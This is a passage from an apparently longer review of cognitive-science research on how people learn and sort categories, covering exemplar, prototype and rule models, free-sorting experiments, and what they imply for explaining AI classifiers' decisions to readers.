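A mismatch on feature j multiplies similarity by e^(−c·wⱼ), which is the factor s from the exclusive-or example. The attention weights make the exemplar model very flexible. If one feature gets all the attention, the model behaves much like someone using a single-feature rule, even though it stores only examples.

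### Prototypes that nobody has seen

In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele published the experiment that made the prototype view a serious theory of learning. In this kind of study, the experimenter scatters nine dots at random on a grid, treats that pattern as the prototype, and makes the category's members by shifting the dots. Participants learn to sort the shifted patterns and don't see the prototype until the test.

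*Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) summarizes findings by Posner and Keele and several later teams. People classified the prototype, which they had not seen before, almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had practised, and better than other new patterns. When tested several days later, they had forgotten much more about the practised patterns than about the prototype. These results suggest that people store an average as well as individual patterns, and that the average lasts longer.

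Exemplar theory can explain the first result without assuming that people store an average. The prototype resembles many stored patterns, whereas Nosofsky and Johansen point out that a practised pattern may closely resemble only itself. Medin and Schaffer thought that similarity among the stored patterns might also explain the forgetting. Much of a practised pattern's advantage comes from one exact match, and that advantage would shrink as memory for the pattern became less precise.

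The two theories differ more clearly over how steeply accuracy should rise towards the centre of a category. According to *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning*, comparing an item with a single central point produces a steep typicality gradient, while comparing it with scattered examples produces a flat one because no item can be close to all of them. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization: The View from Animal Cognition*, report that macaques learning families of shapes showed the steep gradient. The prototype model fitted the results closely, while the exemplar model's predictions were often wrong by about 10%.

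### Six ways to divide eight shapes

Dot patterns have no obvious features, so experiments with them can't show whether people look for rules. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins used eight simpler shapes that varied in three features (form, size and colour), with two possible values for each. They divided the shapes into two groups of four. If the features are treated as interchangeable, there are only six kinds of division.

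Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning*, partly repeated the study and found the same order of difficulty. Each of the 120 participants learned two of the six types, so 40 people learned each type. Training ended when a participant completed four consecutive sets of eight trials without a mistake or reached 400 trials. The error rates below come from Jagadish and colleagues, who plot the data from this replication. The third column shows how many of the eight shapes the best single-feature rule would classify correctly.

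| Type | What decides membership | Best single-feature rule | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One feature | 8 of 8 | Zero after four blocks |
| II | Exclusive-or of two features | 4 of 8 | 3.2% |
| III | One-feature rule with exceptions | 6 of 8 | 6.1% |
| IV | At least two of three features | 6 of 8 | 6.5% |
| V | One-feature rule with exceptions | 6 of 8 | 7.5% |
| VI | All three features together | 4 of 8 | 10.6% |

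People learn the single-feature type of category fastest, which is the best evidence in this literature for explanations that name one feature. If a classifier uses one feature, people will have little trouble learning to predict its decisions.

The order in which people learn the other types is harder to explain. Type IV is a small version of the lender's classifier, and Type II is the two-signature program with an irrelevant third feature added. *REFRESH* (Sanborn, Heller and colleagues, 2021) explains that if people relied on similarity alone, they should learn Types III to V before Type II. But they learned Type II first, apparently because they can ignore one feature completely, while Types III to V require all three.

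This advantage depends on the features. Sanborn and colleagues describe a study that used only shape, size and colour and varied which two of them mattered. Type II was reliably easier than Type IV only when size and colour mattered. The advantage also disappears with features that are hard to see separately, such as the hue and saturation of a colour. The preference for single features seems to develop with experience, since three-year-olds struggled with Type I but did as well as adults on Type IV.

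The order does not prove that people form rules either. Nosofsky and Johansen report that an exemplar model accounts very well for the six types, because its attention weights can shift towards the features that matter. A person who stores examples and attends only to colour is hard to tell apart from one who has learned a rule about colour.

### The 5-4 categories

Medin and Schaffer designed categories for which adding up features and comparing examples give different answers. In their second experiment, participants learned to sort nine geometric forms that varied in shape, size, colour and position. Category A had five members and category B had four:

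A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111

B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

Each feature is usually 1 in category A, so the category's prototype is 1111. Category B's prototype is 0000, although half its members have a 1 on the second feature.

Consider 1010, a member of A. Suppose the person attends equally to all four features, so that each weight is 1/4, and that c is about 2.8, so that each mismatch halves the similarity. The item differs from each prototype in two places, so both similarities are 1/4. The prototype model gives

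P(A) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/4) = 0.50

For the exemplar model, the number of mismatches between 1010 and the five members of A is 1, 0, 1, 3 and 3. Their similarities are 1/2, 1, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, for a total of 2.25. The members of B differ from it in 2, 2, 3 and 2 places, for a total of 0.875. The exemplar model therefore gives

P(A) = 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.875) = 0.72

The item 1110 is also in A. It differs from 1111 in one place and from 0000 in three, so the prototype model gives it 0.80. The exemplar model gives it only about 0.65, because it is one feature away from two members of B. Changing the attention weights can't make the prototype model prefer 1010, since 1110 has all of 1010's typical A features and one more.

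People did better on 1010, as the exemplar model predicts. Across Medin and Schaffer's four experiments, which used geometric forms and schematic faces, their exemplar model consistently gave the better account. Its main idea is that similarities on individual features multiply, so one close match and one distant match add up to more similarity than two middling ones (s + s³ is greater than 2s² whenever s is between 0 and 1). Medin and Schaffer add that, with multiplication, a mismatch on one feature can be almost enough to rule an item out. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but nobody counts it as one, because it isn't alive.

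### Whether the 5-4 result generalizes

Smith and Minda (1998) argue in *Prototypes in the Mist* that the design of experiments like this one favours exemplars. The categories usually have about four members each, which participants see repeatedly, so memorizing them is the obvious strategy. The members also have little in common, so people have little reason to form a summary. Participants may learn a label for each item, much as they would learn names for faces, with no sense that the items form a category.

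The second complaint can be checked with Smith and Minda's measure of how distinct two categories are. It divides the average number of features that items share within a category by the average number they share across categories. A ratio of 1 would mean that items resemble members of their own category no more than they resemble members of the other. The ratio is 1.83 for the categories in Smith and Minda's first experiment and about 1.45 for the 5-4 categories, with each item's match to itself included in both calculations.

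They also object to averaging participants' results before fitting a model. In their earlier work, averaging put the prototype model at a disadvantage and hid how well that model fitted many individuals' results.

The exemplar model has since had some success beyond these small sets of four-feature drawings. *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning* applies it to types of rock. The model predicted people's overall accuracy, how their performance depended on the examples they had studied, and which types they confused. But this success doesn't make the 5-4 result evidence about how people approach a large, well-structured category.

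### From prototypes to remembered items

Smith and Minda also objected that most researchers fitted their models only to data from the end of training. By then participants have seen each item so often that they may have memorized it, even if they began with a different strategy. Smith and Minda therefore fitted both models to data from successive stages of learning.

The items were nonsense words such as "gafuzi" and "wysero", which differ in all six letters. In the more revealing condition, each category had seven words: a prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and one exception that shared five of its six letters with the other category's prototype. In the first experiment, 32 students each classified words 392 times, hearing a whoop after each correct answer and a low buzz after each mistake.

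*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of this condition in the second experiment, in which 16 people each completed 560 trials. Participants soon got the prototypes and the ordinary words right but put the exceptions in the wrong category. Their answers on the exceptions didn't improve over the first three of ten stages, began to improve around the fourth, and became mostly correct about halfway through. The prototype model fitted participants' answers better in the early stages, and the exemplar model fitted them better in the later ones. Smith and Minda found that when the categories were smaller and less distinct, the exemplar model fitted better almost from the start.

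The formulas show why the exceptions are informative. The table gives the probability of a correct answer for the category with prototype 000000 and exception 111101, assuming equal attention to all six letters. In the first case, each mismatch multiplies similarity by 1/2. In the second, each mismatch multiplies it by 1/4, which corresponds to doubling the sensitivity c.

| | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
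|---|---|---|
| Prototype, factor 1/2 | 98% | 84% |
| Exception, factor 1/2 | 6% | 42% |
| Prototype, factor 1/4 | Over 99% | 90% |
| Exception, factor 1/4 | Under 1% | 64% |

Greater sensitivity helps the exemplar model classify the exception correctly, but it makes the prototype model even more likely to misclassify it. Someone who uses only these prototypes will therefore never learn the exceptions, however much they practice. Early in learning, however, the exemplar model can't easily produce nearly perfect accuracy on the prototype and very poor accuracy on the exception at the same time.

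Animals show the same progression. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues describe a macaque that kept misclassifying four exceptions over 60,000 trials, about 15,000 of which tested the exceptions. Two of the three macaques in that study eventually learned the exceptions. In a similar task with colours, both pigeons and people at first responded as if they were using prototypes and ended up memorizing. Smith, who worked on both papers, argues that the early trials matter more, because a monkey in the wild wouldn't survive thousands of mistakes about eagles. Early trials also matter more for a person who sees a handful of AI explanations and must then predict the next decision.

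### When extra features hurt

All these items have six features or fewer, but most everyday things have many more. Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues (2019) tested how adding features affects learning in *Do additional features help or hurt category learning?* They were concerned about the "curse of dimensionality", which means that the number of possible items grows exponentially with the number of features. Sixteen features with two values each allow 65,536 items. Some earlier studies had found that extra features hurt learning, while others had found that they helped or made no difference.

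Vong and colleagues recruited 886 people online to classify drawings of amoebas as "bivimias" or "lorifens". The features were the amoeba's legs, each of which came in two versions. Some participants saw amoebas with 4 features, some with 10 and some with 16. Everyone had 100 trials with feedback, and in every group at least one feature alone predicted the right category 90% of the time.

The groups also differed in how well the other features predicted the category. In the "single" condition, these features were useless because they predicted it only half the time. In the "all" condition, every feature was 90% predictive, so the category had a family resemblance structure. In an intermediate condition, one feature was 90% predictive and the rest were 70% predictive.

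When only one feature mattered (the single condition), people who saw 4 features were about 15 percentage points more accurate than those who saw 16, and most of the drop occurred between 4 and 10 features. The gap was 11 points in the intermediate condition. In the "all" condition, the number of features had no detectable effect. People who saw 4 features were 2 points less accurate than those who saw 16, well within the margin of error.

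A second experiment, with 888 people, tested whether the "all" condition had been too easy for extra features to matter. It used only family resemblance categories and made every feature 90%, 80% or 70% predictive. Accuracy fell by about 11 points with each step down, but the number of features still had no effect.

Surprisingly, the extra features didn't help. In these experiments each leg gives independent evidence about the category, so 16 legs contain far more information than 4. At the 70% level, someone who went with the majority of the legs, guessing when they were tied, would be right about 78% of the time with 4 legs and 95% with 16. In the last block, the participants averaged 63%, which is less than the 70% they would have scored by learning what any one leg meant and ignoring the rest.

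Vong and colleagues explain both results by limited capacity, and they compared three computer models to test the idea. The "optimal" model, a probabilistic version of a prototype, learns from all the features on every trial. The "rule" model tries one single-feature rule at a time and drops it after a mistake. The "limited" model keeps a record of how often each feature goes with each category, but on any trial it consults and updates only one of them. It chooses features according to their past success, scoring each one as

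u = (1 + correct predictions) / (2 + trials using that feature)

Every feature starts with a score of 1/2. A feature that has been right on three of four trials scores 4/6, so the model is more likely to choose it than an untried one.

A learner like this has to search for the useful feature in the single condition, and every useless leg makes the search longer. In the "all" condition every leg is equally useful, so the learner doesn't have to search and gains nothing from additional legs. The optimal model did much better than people in every condition. The rule and limited models both matched the average results closely, but the limited model was the best match for most individuals. The main exceptions were in the hardest conditions, where many people seemed to be guessing.

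Limited capacity is one possible reason people use so little information. Vong and colleagues suggest another, which is that people may have adapted to a world where features tend to go together, so they can infer most features from a few. They also acknowledge that their method produced more near-typical amoebas in the "all" condition, but people in that condition still did better when the comparison was restricted to amoebas that were equally likely to appear.

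The study distinguishes how a category is structured from how people learn it, which arguments for "human-like" explanations tend to conflate. A category can have a family resemblance structure even though the people learning it use one feature at a time. This structure makes the category easy to learn because people can succeed with such a narrow focus. The study therefore gives little support to an explanation that lists all sixteen features, even if the model uses them all. It also suggests that when only one feature matters, naming it could be especially useful because the reader would not have to search for it.

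### Knowing the rule and being misled anyway

The participants in these studies had to discover the categories for themselves, whereas someone who reads an explanation is told something about how the decision works. Scott Allen and Lee Brooks examined that situation in 1991 by giving people an explicit rule for sorting drawings of imaginary animals into "builders" and "diggers". An animal was a builder if it had at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. Participants practised on a small set of animals and then classified new ones.

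Some of the new animals closely resembled a practised animal but belonged to the other category. For example, if a practised builder had long legs and spots but a rounded body, the same animal without spots was a digger, even though it still looked like the old builder at a glance. People made more mistakes on such animals, and answered more slowly, than on new animals that resembled a practised member of the correct category. Resemblance to a remembered animal still influenced people even though the rule they had was sufficient.

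The same problem is likely when a rule is given to explain an AI system's decisions. A reader may fully understand the rule and still predict that the system will treat a new case like a similar earlier one. For the lender's borderline applicants, that prediction would often be wrong.

### Whether rules and similarity are separate systems

Allen and Brooks's result fits the idea that people have one system for rules and another for similarity, and that the two can disagree. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues argue that a complete theory needs rules, prototypes and exemplars. On that view, the slow change from prototypes to memorization looks like a change from one process to another.

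Experiments that compare categories separated by one feature with categories separated by a combination of two have also been used to argue for separate rules. In a case Sanborn and colleagues describe, participants found the one-feature categories easier to learn, even though the two-feature categories were further apart and should have been easier based on similarity alone. But the advantage reverses with features that people can't easily attend to separately, which suggests that attention is at least part of the reason for it.

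Nosofsky and Johansen argue that a single exemplar system can reproduce many results that seem to come from rules or prototypes, provided that its attention weights and sensitivity can change. Someone who learns to ignore shape has changed their attention weights, and someone who learns the exceptions may have become more sensitive to small differences. This theory needs only one system, but each new setting makes it harder to refute. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues couldn't find settings that made the exemplar model fit their macaques' behavior.

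Results from the early stages of learning can also be interpreted in more than one way. The RULEX model tries single-feature rules first, then combinations of features, and finally memorizes exceptions. Sanborn and colleagues note that it has matched people's first judgments, which are more rule-like than exemplar models with attention predict. So people may begin with a rule or a prototype, depending partly on whether the experimenter has provided a single feature that separates the categories well. Edmunds and colleagues' objection that a rule-based task tends to make participants look like rule users applies here too.

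For the design of explanations, how many systems people use to categorize matters less than how they behave. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues write that even prominent exemplar theorists accept that rules have an important role in human categorization, and Allen and Brooks showed that similarity still influences people who have a rule.

### Models that do both with one mechanism

Several recent models produce both kinds of behaviour without switching between systems. MacLellan and colleagues use a program called Cobweb, which arranges the examples it has seen in a tree. Individual examples sit at the tips, and each branching point holds a statistical summary of the examples below it, so the tree contains both exemplars and something like prototypes. For each new example, the program can add it to an existing group, start a new group, merge two groups or split one, and it chooses the option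 that makes the groups most informative about their members' features. To classify an item, it combines predictions from up to 100 of the most relevant points in the tree.

Cobweb correctly predicts that people do better on item 1010 than on item 1110 in the 5-4 task. It also reproduces Smith and Minda's transition. It misclassifies the exceptions at first and learns them later, once it has been trained on them often enough to form separate groups for them.

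The success depends on a setting, α, that controls how much evidence the program needs before its summaries depart from an even spread. MacLellan and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the 5-4 task and 2 for the nonsense words. When α was below 0.6, the program classified the exceptions correctly from the first stage, so it showed no transition. They describe this test as qualitative. It shows that one mechanism can produce the pattern, but not that the mechanism predicts when a given person will make the transition.

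Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, model category learning as a memory process instead. Their model, CogAct, builds a network of "chunks", familiar groups of elements that it recognizes as units. If an item matches a chunk, the model adds detail to that chunk; otherwise it creates a new one. It then links the chunk to a category label if both are in short-term memory at the same time. The model in effect memorizes the four exclusive-or cases. Without modification, it also correctly identified the author of 41 out of 60 literary texts by six authors and the composer of 42 out of 60 pieces of music by four composers.

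CogAct's performance on the 5-4 task is less persuasive as an account of how people categorize. It assigned the new item 1111 to category B, although 1111 has every feature typical of A. It put only three of the seven new items in the expected category, which is the one whose prototype the item more closely resembles or, if the item is midway between the two prototypes, the one that MacLellan and colleagues list. Bennett and Gobet use the task to show that the model can learn such categories, and its performance shouldn't count as evidence that it generalizes as people do.

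Other models suggest that people could learn these habits from the world. Jagadish and colleagues trained a neural network on thousands of category-learning problems that a language model generated to resemble real ones. Type I was then easy for the network to learn and Type VI hard, and the network relied more on examples as it learned, although it learned much faster than people do. Sanborn and colleagues' model, REFRESH, has no rules and no built-in features to attend to. It groups similar items and learns what shape such groups usually have. After experience with natural categories, which tend to line up with features such as colour and shape, it shows the same preference for single features as people, so this preference doesn't require a separate system for rules.

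### What invented items leave out

The experimenter's control over what participants know has a drawback. Participants in the 5-4 experiment learn about four features that the experimenter has chosen, each with two clearly different values, so they never have to work out which properties are worth noticing. Bennett and Gobet make the same criticism of the models, which usually receive a list of features instead of the item itself. Even the successful work on rocks relied on people's judgments of similarity or on features taken from geology textbooks, so people had done part of the categorizing before the model began.

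Invented features also have no purpose. An amoeba's legs don't help it build anything, and nothing explains why a lorifen has one kind of leg and a bivimia another. Participants can't use causal knowledge, such as that wings are for flying, so these experiments can neither support nor refute the theory-based view. Participants also get immediate and reliable feedback after nearly every guess, which few people get when they learn everyday words and even fewer get when they use an AI system.

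The 5-4 result shows that people can classify by comparing examples, and Smith and Minda's result shows that they can begin with something like a prototype. Neither shows which kind of concept people have of games, furniture or birds, or which kind they would form if nobody had sorted the items into categories for them.

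## Experiments in which people sort freely or explain a category

In a free-sorting experiment, people divide a pile of cards into whatever groups seem natural, with no feedback and no right answer. They usually split the cards by one feature, although Eleanor Rosch expected them to build groups around prototypes. This tendency is the strongest evidence for the assumption behind single-feature explanations.

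### Ten animals and two piles

Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987), in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, wanted to study how people sort by family resemblance, and spent four experiments almost entirely failing to find anyone who did. Their basic set was ten cartoon animals with four features: an angular or rounded head, four or eight legs, spots or stripes, and a short or long tail. With each feature written as 1 or 0, the animals were:

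1111, 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111

0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000

Each row is a family resemblance group, with a prototype followed by four animals that each differ from it in one feature. Participants got the cards in a random order and had to sort them into two equal groups in a way that seemed natural or sensible. Sorting by the first feature alone produces the same groups, except that 0111 and 1000 swap places.

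Overall similarity favours the rows. Count the features an animal shares with the other members of its own group, subtract the features it shares with members of the other group, and average over all ten animals. The result is 3.2 for the rows and 1.6 for the single-feature split. But a person who looks only at the feature they are splitting by gets 4 for the split and 0.8 for the rows. (These figures come from recounting the list above. The paper prints 2.0 in place of 1.6 and 2 in place of 0.8, which doesn't change either comparison.)

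In the first experiment, every participant split the animals by one feature. Medin and colleagues then tried to encourage sorting by family resemblance. They added two features, drew every long tail differently, and told people to use all the features. They replaced the animals with descriptions of women, such as "careless, relaxed, gullible, affectionate", and had some people sort these from memory. They also told people the animals came from two genetically related groups, and in one version labelled one prototype as best adapted to life at the top of the water and the other as best adapted to life at the bottom. The table gives the number of people who sorted in each way, including in the later experiments that succeeded.

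| What people sorted | By one feature | By family resemblance | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with six features | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Animals, with instructions to use every feature | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Descriptions of women, in view or from memory | 17 | 1 | 22 |
| Animals, with a story about ancestry and adaptation | 49 | 0 | 1 |
| Introverted and extroverted traits, same words repeated | 7 | 3 | 2 |
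| The same traits in varied words | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Repeated words, plus a hint that half the women were extroverts | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Animals, plus a hint that half could fly | 14 | 9 | 1 |

When people sorted descriptions of women, they relied on a single feature less often, but they didn't sort by family resemblance either. Several people separated the women they liked from the ones they didn't.

In the fourth experiment, each feature had three values instead of two, so no feature divided the twelve animals evenly in two. Fourteen of 41 people split them by one feature anyway. Some put short tails on one side and long tails on the other, then inspected the medium tails for tiny differences in length. One person used slight differences in how far each drawing was from the top of its card. Eight people produced the family resemblance groups, but only one described a method consistent with family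 resemblance sorting. Most of the others had started with one feature and used a second to place the animals left over.

People did sort differently when they had a reason for the features to go together. In the fifth experiment, people sorted lists of symptoms in which two pairs of symptoms always varied together. Only one pair, such as dizziness and earache, had an obvious connection. Of 38 people, 21 sorted by the connected pair, 7 by the unconnected pair and 4 by the single symptom that would also have given two equal groups. Some explained that an ear infection could cause both symptoms. The hints about extroverts and flying also worked by giving people an idea that tied several features together. Hints about occupation ("spies" and "truckstop waitresses") had little effect, perhaps because people's stereotypes didn't match the experimenters'.

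The successful cases may not count against the single-feature assumption. A group of extroverts is polythetic in its visible traits, since an extrovert can be a daydreamer, but everyone in it may share the underlying trait of extroversion. Medin and colleagues suggest that family resemblance on the surface may have a deeper common cause. If so, people still like one principle per group, though they need not be able to see it. A designer could take this as an argument for explanations such as "built for flying", which connect several features through one idea. Such an explanation carries the same risk as "wings" does for a reader with a causal theory of birds, because the classifier may have learned the features without the cause.

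### Split first, then place the leftovers

The way some participants matched medium tails to long ones suggested a general method of sorting. In *A Two-Stage Model of Category Construction*, Ahn and Medin (1992) developed this method into a theory that predicts which sets of objects people will sort by family resemblance.

In the first stage, a person picks the most noticeable feature and makes one group for each of its extreme values, such as large and small. If the feature has no natural order, as with shape, the person uses the most common values instead. In the second stage, the person places the remaining objects, usually by their overall similarity to the two groups. Some people skip the comparison and keep using the first feature, for example by putting all medium-sized objects with the large ones.

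Ahn and Medin tested this with starfish-like shapes that varied in size, colour, number of arms and type of edge. They arranged the values so that similarity and the two-stage method gave different answers. Three of their sets were:

| Set | One family resemblance group | The other group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 | 2222, 2221, 2212, 2122, 1222 |
| B | 0000, 0001, 0020, 0100, 2000 | 2222, 2220, 2212, 2022, 1222 |
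| C | 0010, 0011, 0100, 1100, 1001 | 1221, 2212, 2211, 2122, 1122 |

If the first feature in Set A is the most noticeable, the four shapes that start with 0 and the four that start with 2 form the initial groups. That leaves 1000, which clearly belongs with the zeros, and 1222, which clearly belongs with the twos. By adding them to those groups, the person reproduces the family resemblance groups without intending to. The result is the same whichever feature is most noticeable.

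In Set B, the first stage misplaces the shape 2000. That shape resembles the zeros on every feature except the first, but the person sorts by that feature before considering similarity, so 2000 goes with the twos. The second stage assigns only the leftover shapes, so it never corrects the mistake. Set C avoids this problem because no 0 or 2 appears in both groups, although the shapes within its groups are much less alike than those in Set B.

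A theory based on similarity therefore predicts more family resemblance sorting for Set B than for Set C, and the two-stage theory predicts the opposite. Ahn and Medin asked 14 people who had not sorted the shapes to rate how similar they were, then ran the ratings through a clustering program. Every person's ratings produced the family resemblance groups for Set B, but only six of the 14 people's ratings did for Set C. Among the people who sorted the shapes, 20 for each set, none produced those groups for Set B, while seven did for Set C and eleven did for Set A.

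The clearest result came from a small change to the instructions, which required both groups to be the same size. People then had to put the two leftovers in Set A into different groups. All ten people who sorted Set A under this instruction produced the family resemblance groups, while all ten who sorted Set B still split by one feature. When another experiment let people make as many groups as they liked, no one sorted by family resemblance, since they no longer had any leftovers to place.

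The support is weaker for shapes whose features have no natural order. With these shapes, seven of 20 people sorted Set A by family resemblance, and none sorted Set C that way. Ahn and Medin explain the second result by noting that 1 is the most common value in Set C, so many people used it to define a group. They had predicted this.

These counts exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of sorting, because a sort counts as family resemblance only if every card is in the right place. In Set B, someone who follows the two stages using the first feature and puts 1222 with the twos misplaces only 2000. If a classifier labeled the cards by their family resemblance groups, that person would correctly predict nine of the ten labels.

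The two-stage method also suggests how a reader might use an explanation such as "because it has wings". The reader may decide by wings alone when they are clearly present or absent, and consider general resemblance only when the photograph leaves this in doubt. Such a reader would classify a penguin whose flippers are out of view as a bird because of its beak and feathers, but would also classify a bat with its wings spread as a bird, without considering its other features.

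### When people sort by overall similarity

Glenn Regehr and Lee Brooks thought the habit might come from spreading all the cards on a table, which invites people to scan for a simple rule. In 1995 they reported that using ten features instead of four made no difference as long as people saw all the cards at once. They then put the two prototypes side by side, handed people the other cards one at a time, and asked which prototype's group each card should join. Most people now sorted the same materials by family resemblance.

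Milton and Wills, in *The Influence of Stimulus Properties on Category Construction*, repeated this with sets that had the same structure as Medin and colleagues' ten animals. With cards showing four separate geometric shapes, 11 of 14 people sorted by family resemblance. With drawings of butterflies that varied in their antennae, body, wing colour and dots, only 3 of 14 did, and 10 sorted by one feature. Because the butterfly sorters might have overlooked some features, Milton and Wills had another 14 people match identical pairs of butterflies before sorting, which requires noticing all four features, and the totals were the same.

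The difference seems to come from how the features are laid out. In two further experiments, Milton and Wills compared ordinary drawings of butterflies and lamps with versions whose parts were separated. Family resemblance sorting rose from 3 of 24 people to 11 of 24 for the butterflies, and from 12 of 36 to 24 of 36 for the lamps. If family resemblance sorting meant taking in an object as a whole, it should have been easier with the intact drawings. Milton and Wills suggest that people looked at each feature in turn, noted which prototype it matched, and chose the side with more matches. Separating the parts makes this counting easier.

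If this account is right, people who sort by family resemblance are doing the same kind of thing as people who sort by one feature, but more of it.

Pothos and Close (2008), in *One or two dimensions in spontaneous classification*, looked for an explanation in the objects themselves. They proposed that people use whichever features give the most clear-cut groups. To measure this, they calculated how much information it takes to record which pairs of objects are more alike than which other pairs. Groups shorten the record, because they imply that any two members of one group are more alike than two objects from different groups. If L₀ is the length of the record without groups, the length with groups is

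L = L₀ − S + E + G

where S is the information that the groups save, E is the cost of correcting the cases where they are wrong, and G is the cost of specifying who belongs where. For Medin and colleagues' ten animals, the best grouping by one feature cuts the record to 51.57% of its original length. The best grouping by all four features cuts it only to 94.84%. A feature with just two values always gives perfectly neat groups, so the design of the animals may have encouraged the very behaviour that surprised the experimenters.

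Pothos and Close then made two sets of squares with circles inside them. In the first set, the objects formed three reasonably distinct groups by circle size alone or square size alone, but only a vague pattern when both sizes counted. In the second set, they formed no groups by either size alone, but three obvious groups by both together. Twenty people sorted each set into as many groups as they wanted. Hardly any two people would agree exactly with so many possible sorts, so Pothos and Close used the Rand index to measure how close each person came to the predicted groups. The Rand index is the share of all pairs of objects that are together in both sorts or apart in both. People's sorts were closer to the one-feature groups for the first set and to the two-feature groups for the second.

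This calculation can't fully explain how people sorted, since they sorted the geometric shapes and the butterflies differently even though both sets had the same abstract structure. It does show that sorting by one feature is partly a sensible response to objects that one feature divides well. A designer can't count on people to sort a classifier's decisions by one feature if no single feature divides those decisions well.

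### Which kind of sorting takes more effort

Many people who read explanations are busy and rushed, so how people sort under those conditions matters for oversight. Brooks argued in 1978 that people judge by overall similarity when they lack the resources for analysis, and several experiments in the 1980s seemed to confirm this. In a typical one, people saw three objects that differed in size and brightness. One pair was fairly close in both, while another pair was identical in one but far apart in the other. People in a hurry, or with a second task to do, more often paired the two that were close overall.

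Wills, Milton and colleagues, in *Is Overall Similarity Classification Less Effortful Than Single-Dimension Classification?*, object that this task can't settle the question because the feature on which two objects match changes unpredictably, so people have to check both features on every trial, whichever pair they prefer. In another type of experiment, people learned categories that one feature always predicted correctly and the others predicted correctly three-quarters of the time. People who were distracted while learning relied more on overall similarity afterwards. Wills and colleagues reply that finding the one perfect feature among several good ones takes effort, even though using it is easy once it is known.

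They directly tested how much effort it takes to sort by overall similarity, using the procedure that shows two prototypes and one new object at a time. Some participants also had to count the even numbers in a stream they heard as they sorted. The figures are the average share of ten-object blocks that people sorted by overall similarity.

| Manipulation | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting even numbers, object visible for 1.5 seconds | 63% | 14% |
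| Counting even numbers, object visible for 0.3 seconds | 38% | 9% |
| Counting even numbers, everything visible until the response | 41% | 2% |
| Instructions to be careful and meticulous | 36% | 75% |

In the first two experiments, distraction mainly made people's sorting inconsistent, and the rise in single-feature sorting was too small to be reliable. In the third, single-feature sorting rose from 53% to 91%. People who began by sorting on overall similarity had larger working memories than those who began with one feature. They held an average of 3.7 words in mind while checking sums, compared with 2.4 for the others. This difference appeared only in the first of eight blocks, so practice may make up for a smaller working memory.

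In the first experiment of *Combination and Differentiation Theories of Categorization* (Thomas, Kapoor and Srinivasan, 2025), 45 students learned two categories of fish-like drawings from feedback rather than by sorting freely. Each drawing had five features, one of which always indicated the correct category. The students then classified new fish in which that feature indicated one category and the others indicated the opposite one. Afterwards they described their method, and two raters who didn't know the hypothesis judged how many features each description involved.

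The 20 students who used fewer than two features averaged 1.5 seconds per fish. The 14 who used between two and four averaged 3.4 seconds, and the five who used four or more averaged 7.1. The correlation between features used and time taken was 0.60. The raters agreed only moderately, and six descriptions were too unclear to use. Looking at more places takes longer, but a later experiment by Thomas and colleagues indicates that eye movements don't account for all the extra time. People also need time to remember which category each feature goes with.

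On balance, this evidence favours Wills and colleagues for unfamiliar objects with separate features. They admit they haven't fully explained the older results with three objects, and Thomas and colleagues limit their own conclusion to features that don't overlap in space. Everyday categories also differ, because people recognize a dog almost instantly after years of practice.

The amoeba experiments suggested that readers don't have to search for the one useful feature if an explanation names it. Given the evidence on effort, using that feature should then be easy even for someone in a hurry. But if the classifier combines five features, a hurried reader who sees all five will probably pick one, and will mispredict the classifier in much the same way as someone told only about that one.

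### Whether the habit is American

Nearly all of these participants were students at American or British universities. Gregory Murphy has suggested that college-educated Americans may treat a request to sort things into two groups as a test question, because the standardized tests they grew up with often require finding one critical property.

In 2002 Ara Norenzayan, Edward Smith, Beom Jun Kim and Richard Nisbett reported a cultural difference of this kind. They showed people an object and two groups of similar objects. All the members of one group shared the same feature with the object. The members of the other group resembled it more closely overall, but there was no one feature that they all shared with it. European American students tended to choose the group with the common feature. Chinese and Korean students relied more on overall resemblance, and Asian Americans fell in between or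 resembled the European Americans.

The American half of this result has not replicated well. Murphy, David Bosch and ShinWoo Kim used the same kind of task in 2017 with American undergraduates and people recruited online. In five experiments, the Americans consistently preferred overall similarity. A sixth experiment, with Korean students, repeated another of the original findings: people chose the group with the common feature more often when asked which group the object belonged to than when asked which group it resembled. The wording of the question may therefore be a more reliable guide to how readers will categorize an object than their nationality is.

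Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, asked what people consider good categorizing. Their studies included 2,130 people from English-speaking Western samples and 697 Mandarin speakers in a Chinese sample. In the categorization part, participants considered how a rational person and a reasonable person would match an object to a group, either by one feature that all the members shared or by "good enough" overall similarity. They expected people to associate rationality with the single feature and reasonableness with similarity. They report that using the word "rational" or "reasonable" influenced which strategy people used.

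They also found that people regard both rationality and reasonableness as forms of careful thought. This fits the evidence that judging similarity takes effort, so a designer can't assume that people only respect decisions based on one shared feature. Someone reading about a refused loan might well want the lender to be both rational and reasonable.

### What happens when people have to explain

Sorting experiments show which groups people make when nobody asks them to justify anything until the end. Joseph Jay Williams and Tania Lombrozo studied how asking people for an explanation affects their learning. In experiments they published in 2010, people studied eight robots labeled as "glorps" or "drents". Body shape was the obvious clue, but it matched the labels of only six robots, while a subtler difference in the feet matched all eight.

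Some participants had to explain why each robot might be a glorp or a drent. Others described the robots, thought aloud or studied them freely. The explainers were more likely to discover the difference in the feet and use it to classify new robots, but they remembered less about individual details than the participants who described the robots. Williams and Lombrozo argue that explaining a case means showing that it follows from a general pattern, so people who try to explain look for a pattern that covers as many cases as possible.

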